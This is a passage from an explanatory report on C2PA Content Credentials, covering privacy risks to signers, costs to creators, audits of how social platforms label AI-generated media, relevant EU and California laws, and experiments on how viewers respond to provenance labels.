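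Preserving Content Credentials is a lot of work for a broadcaster, because every system between the camera and the viewer has to keep them intact. Kodera reports that more of the still photographs reaching broadcasters now carry C2PA data, but video is further behind. Sony released the first C2PA camcorder in 2025, but stations can't shoot everything on it. Adobe Premiere supports credentials, but the specialist programs that newsrooms use to edit reports do not. Stations would also need new video servers, encoders and archive systems, and Japanese broadcasters can't yet send the data over the air. Kodera's recommendations include writing C2PA support into purchasing requirements and measuring how many credentials survive the production process. The second seems especially sensible, because a newsroom might otherwise sign everything without noticing that its own website removes the credentials.

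### Privacy

A record of where a picture came from can endanger the person who took it. Even if the file contains no name, a location, a time or a device's identity may be enough for a hostile government to find them.

World Privacy Forum, a US research group, studied these risks between October 2023 and June 2025. In its report, the group notes that the C2PA tells companies to seek consent before collecting personal data but can't enforce this in other companies' products. The C2PA acknowledges in its document on harms that its tools could contribute to human-rights violations and that states might abuse them.

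WITNESS returned to the subject in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026), a report by Jacobo Castellanos Rivadeneira. The report uses scenarios involving hostile actors, and the experience of journalists, human-rights defenders and filmmakers, to look for gaps in how the system is governed. WITNESS argues that provenance records could make surveillance worse without the right safeguards, but it does not reject them.

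Supporters point out that signers don't have to give their names. Version 1.3 of the C2PA specification already allowed a signer to be a pseudonym, an anonymous party or a device. But this may not keep them anonymous. If a phone signs every picture with the same certificate and its owner posts a holiday photograph under their own name, anyone who compares the certificates can connect that person to a picture of a police beating they posted anonymously.

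World Privacy Forum found limits to redaction, another feature that supporters point to. Nobody can redact the list of actions, such as crops and colour changes, because the specification treats it as essential to the file's history. Redacted information may also remain accessible elsewhere, such as in an earlier copy.

Redaction therefore helps a careful editor who receives a file privately, but it comes too late for a witness who has already posted the original.

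Anonymous signing would deal with the problem more directly. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) sets out options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In its example, a photographer documenting abuses wants to show an affiliation with a news agency such as Reuters without revealing which of its photographers took the picture. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, since a court or government could then force it to disclose the name. Cryptographers have long known how to build signatures that prove membership of a group without identifying the member. *Anonymous C2PA* (Merrill and Scheffler, November 2026) examines whether anonymous provenance is feasible at large scale.

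Anonymity is hard to combine with revocation. If someone uses a stolen key to make forgeries, somebody must be able to cancel the key's signatures without learning whose key it was. Apple puts the same Apple signature on every reference image, so outsiders can't tell whether two of them came from one phone, but Apple can still revoke a sensor's pictures. This protects photographers' anonymity from the public but makes them dependent on Apple's cloud service, which is another objection InfoQ collected from developers.

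### The cost to small creators

A product must pass the Conformance Program before it can get a certificate on the official list, and these certificates cost money. Most photographers don't pay for certificates directly, because their camera or software signs for them, but they may pay other fees. Sony's licence and its basic plan for authenticity reports together cost about $121 a year. World Privacy Forum also found a camera maker that planned to offer signing functions only to selected media outlets.

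The fees will matter more if unsigned work loses value, which C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns may happen. Buyers could start to pay more for credentialed pictures, which would shut out marginalised communities and smaller media that lack the tools or can't use them safely. World Privacy Forum quotes a researcher who used C2PA in an election observation mission and similarly feared that warnings about "unknown" origin would make the public distrust authentic material.

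Some ways of signing media are cheaper. Adobe offers a free web app that attaches credentials to finished work, although its signature can't show how the work was made. ProofMode, an open-source phone app that grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project, has passed the Conformance Program and is on the official trust list. A freelance photographer can therefore produce a trusted signature with an ordinary Android phone, which isn't possible with a far more expensive Leica or Canon.

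## What social platforms do with the credentials, and what viewers make of them

A social platform can read a Content Credential when someone uploads a file, show viewers an AI label (a notice that someone made or altered the post with AI), and keep the credential attached so that other people can check it. People could count any one of these as support for the standard. But if a platform deletes the credential after using it to add a label, viewers have to trust the platform's label.

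### What the platforms promise

Platforms have mostly promised labels. TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Meta promised that same year to use them for images, and Pinterest did so in April 2025. Neither company mentioned video.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of four large platforms in August 2026. The next month they uploaded AI-generated files and, where they could, downloaded the posts to see which signals remained.

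| Platform | What it says it checks | Where its AI labels appear | What downloaded copies contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Meta's AI tools and "industry-standard" signals | On the post, or only in its description | Few of the original signals |
| TikTok | Its own AI effects and C2PA data | On the post | Few of the original signals, but a new credential recording TikTok's label |
| X | Not stated | On the post | Few of the original signals |
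| YouTube | Its own AI tools, C2PA data and an internal system | On the video, or only in its description | C2PA data in some copies |

The signals that survived best were those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools look for, which include Google's SynthID watermark.

YouTube has made the most specific commitment. In May 2026 it began labelling realistic AI video automatically, and creators can contest a label they think is wrong. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* explains that they can't remove the label if YouTube's own tools made the video or C2PA data show that it is entirely AI-generated. YouTube also said that every AI label would now be visible without opening the description. In late August, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 82% of the labels they collected on YouTube were visible in this way, compared with 60% on Instagram.

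Ordinary websites can lose credentials too. Many deliver pictures through a content delivery network, which may drop an image's metadata when resizing it. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest of these networks, joined the CAI in February 2025 and added a setting that preserves credentials. The setting covers only sites that use Cloudflare's image service and turn it on, so PetaPixel's headline, *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet*, overstates its reach. A newspaper can use the setting to keep credentials on the pictures on its own site, but the setting has no effect when a reader reposts one on Instagram.

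### Four tests of the labels

In October 2025, The Washington Post made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a notice ("Altered or synthetic content") within a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms stripped the credential. One video is weak evidence of how often labels appear, particularly as some of the companies had never promised to label video. The finding that platforms strip credentials is more convincing, since all eight are unlikely to have done so by chance.

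Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

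IPTC traced much of this unevenness to the kinds of data each platform seemed to read. Meta's generator wrote its AI notice into ordinary IPTC photo metadata, while Google's and OpenAI's put theirs inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram apparently looked only for the IPTC metadata, and LinkedIn only for the manifest. Pinterest looked for both but missed Google's manifests, which were more complex than OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both places, which seems an easy fix.

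For the fourth test, on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube, which received only the videos.

The results for each tool allow a rough check on whether Content Credentials help:

| AI tool | Verifiable Content Credential? | Uploads labelled |
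|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Yes | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | Yes | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| Runway | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| HappyHorse | No | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | No | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | No | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | No | 1 of 7 |

In total, the platforms labelled 28 of 38 uploads that had a verifiable credential (74%) and 8 of 21 that didn't (38%). This doesn't prove that the credentials caused the labels, because the whole gap comes from Luma and Kling. The platforms labelled 5 of 7 uploads from HappyHorse and Meta AI, which use other metadata, about the same rate as for uploads with credentials.

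Some files also had several signals. Gemini's contain a SynthID watermark as well as a manifest, while TikTok may simply recognise the output of its own tool, CapCut, and X that of Grok. A credential did not guarantee a label either, since TikTok says it reads C2PA data but labelled neither of OpenAI's files. A better experiment would upload the same file with and without its manifest.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people through keyword searches and studied a random 500 by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants". The researchers judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes, based on their reading of EU guidance. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 48%. On X and YouTube, the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform or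 the creator had added a label, so automatic detection may have caught fewer than 14.

Across the full 500 posts, the median deepfake with a known view count had 160,000 views. The count includes only posts with clear signs of fakery, so it may leave out the most convincing deepfakes.

The figures of one in eight, 33% and 61% don't establish a trend, because the tests used different files, AI tools and platforms. The 33% from August 2026 isn't comparable with the other two, because it describes posts by strangers who may have removed the signals, whereas the testers left theirs intact. Indicator's two audits are the most comparable pair, and every platform except Instagram did better in the second. Instagram's rate then rose from 14% in March to 82% in the September test. A jump that large probably reflects a real change in what Instagram detects, though 17 uploads from one account can't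 establish its size.

In response to the first audit, Andy Parsons of the CAI conceded to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent". Parsons said that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, and expected more of them to display it in the coming months.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator in March that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn of IPTC said that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and needed only the will. Quinn's claim is slightly unfair, because IPTC itself found that Google and OpenAI were using different versions of the specification, which is a technical obstacle. But few organizations are better placed to remove that obstacle than Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all have seats on the C2PA's steering committee.

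### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also visibly disclose that they did so. As Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, the second duty exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, who may account for a large share of the deepfakes on social media. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the September test came too early to capture the law's full effect.

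Article 50 of the AI Act applies to the companies that provide the AI and to the people who use it, although The Next Web described the Act as requiring platforms to label AI content. The main EU law for platforms is the Digital Services Act, which requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as a possible measure but doesn't require them. The European Commission's election guidelines also recommend that labels stay in place when users reshare a post.

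California is stricter with platforms. From 1 January 2027, AB 853, a law signed in October 2025, will require large platforms to make information about whether AI generated or altered a post "conspicuously available". It will also ban them from knowingly stripping provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard. If California enforces that ban, it could matter more than any of the labelling rules, because stripping was the only failure The Washington Post found on every platform it tested.

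None of these laws requires C2PA by name. The EU accepts metadata, watermarks or other signals, and California's wording would allow a rival standard, although C2PA is the obvious candidate.

### Whether labels help viewers

Experiments on viewers began before most platforms showed any provenance data. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated how much they trusted each picture or video and whether they believed the claim attached to it, then rated everything again after seeing the same feed with provenance records. Two of the five authors, including Parsons, were Adobe employees, so the CAI has known about the results from the start.

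The records worked as their designers hoped in many cases. Trust in deceptive media mostly fell, particularly when the record revealed that someone had combined several images into one. But some people also lost confidence in honest posts, and an incomplete or invalid record made this worse. Participants confused the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. This mistake is understandable, but it damages the system because harmless recompression can make a manifest invalid.

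A clear warning doesn't fully cancel the effect of a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. For the first two, they filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe. They then made a deepfake of the scene by swapping in another actor's face, and a control version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

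In the second experiment, 87% of the people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video. A warning that this particular video was a deepfake cut the figure to 47%, compared with 10% in the control group. Some people may have ignored the warning because they didn't believe it, but disbelief can't explain every case. In the first experiment, 54% of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to find the official guilty.

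The scenario may have exaggerated the effect. The official was fictional, so a participant could reasonably have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. Still, the third experiment used a different story and a fully AI-generated video, and a warning reduced the equivalent figure only from 88% to 56%.

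Since platforms miss so many fakes, labels might also mislead people about unlabeled posts. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, six real photographs and six images made or altered with AI, and judged whether the events shown had happened. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

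Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The wording made no detectable difference. People who saw labels were also slightly more confident in the unlabelled images, by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points.

Most of the increase in that second result seems to come from real photographs, where extra confidence is welcome. For unlabelled AI images, the estimated rise was about 1 point and not statistically significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question. The result is therefore only weak evidence that partial labelling makes people believe the fakes it misses, though even a 1-point effect could matter across billions of views.

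The evidence that labels can damage true content is somewhat stronger. Besides Feng and colleagues' result, Lin and Zhang found in an experiment with 433 people that disclosing AI use made correct science texts seem less credible. Labels can also inform people without changing their minds. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that nearly 95% of participants believed labels saying who or what had written a policy message, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them. The last two experiments used text, so they are only a rough guide to how people respond to labels on pictures.

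### The liar's dividend and the missing credential

Labels are meant to stop people believing fakes, but people can also wrongly dismiss real footage. The law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney coined "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the advantage deepfakes give to someone caught on camera, who can now claim the recording is fake (Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* traces the history).

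Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment shows how well such a claim might work. They showed some participants the genuine film of the official but told them it was a deepfake. The share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. The false claim here came as a formal warning. An accused politician would presumably be less persuasive, though the politician's supporters would be keener to believe the claim.

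A valid credential from a camera is good evidence against this kind of lie. But if people come to expect credentials, a liar can cite a missing one as evidence that a real picture is fake. How much a missing credential should count depends on how common credentials are. If a share *c* of real pictures and a share *f* of AI-generated ones reach viewers with a credential, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-generated by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*).

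If 90% of real pictures had credentials and no AI-generated ones did, a missing credential would multiply the odds that a picture is AI-generated by ten. On social media, the share with credentials is probably tiny for both kinds of picture at present, because the platforms strip most credentials. The factor is therefore close to 1, and a missing credential is almost no evidence either way. PetaPixel wrote in June 2025 that "basically no photos published online" had C2PA data. Before upload, the factor may even be below 1, since many AI generators now sign their output and most cameras don't. If 1% of real pictures and 20% of AI-generated ones had credentials, a missing credential would multiply the odds by about 0.8, making the picture slightly more likely to be real.

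Few viewers will do this calculation, and participants in Feng and colleagues' study already read too much into incomplete records. For now, a witness who films a crime on a phone that signs its videos should keep the original file, because the copy on social media has probably lost its credential.
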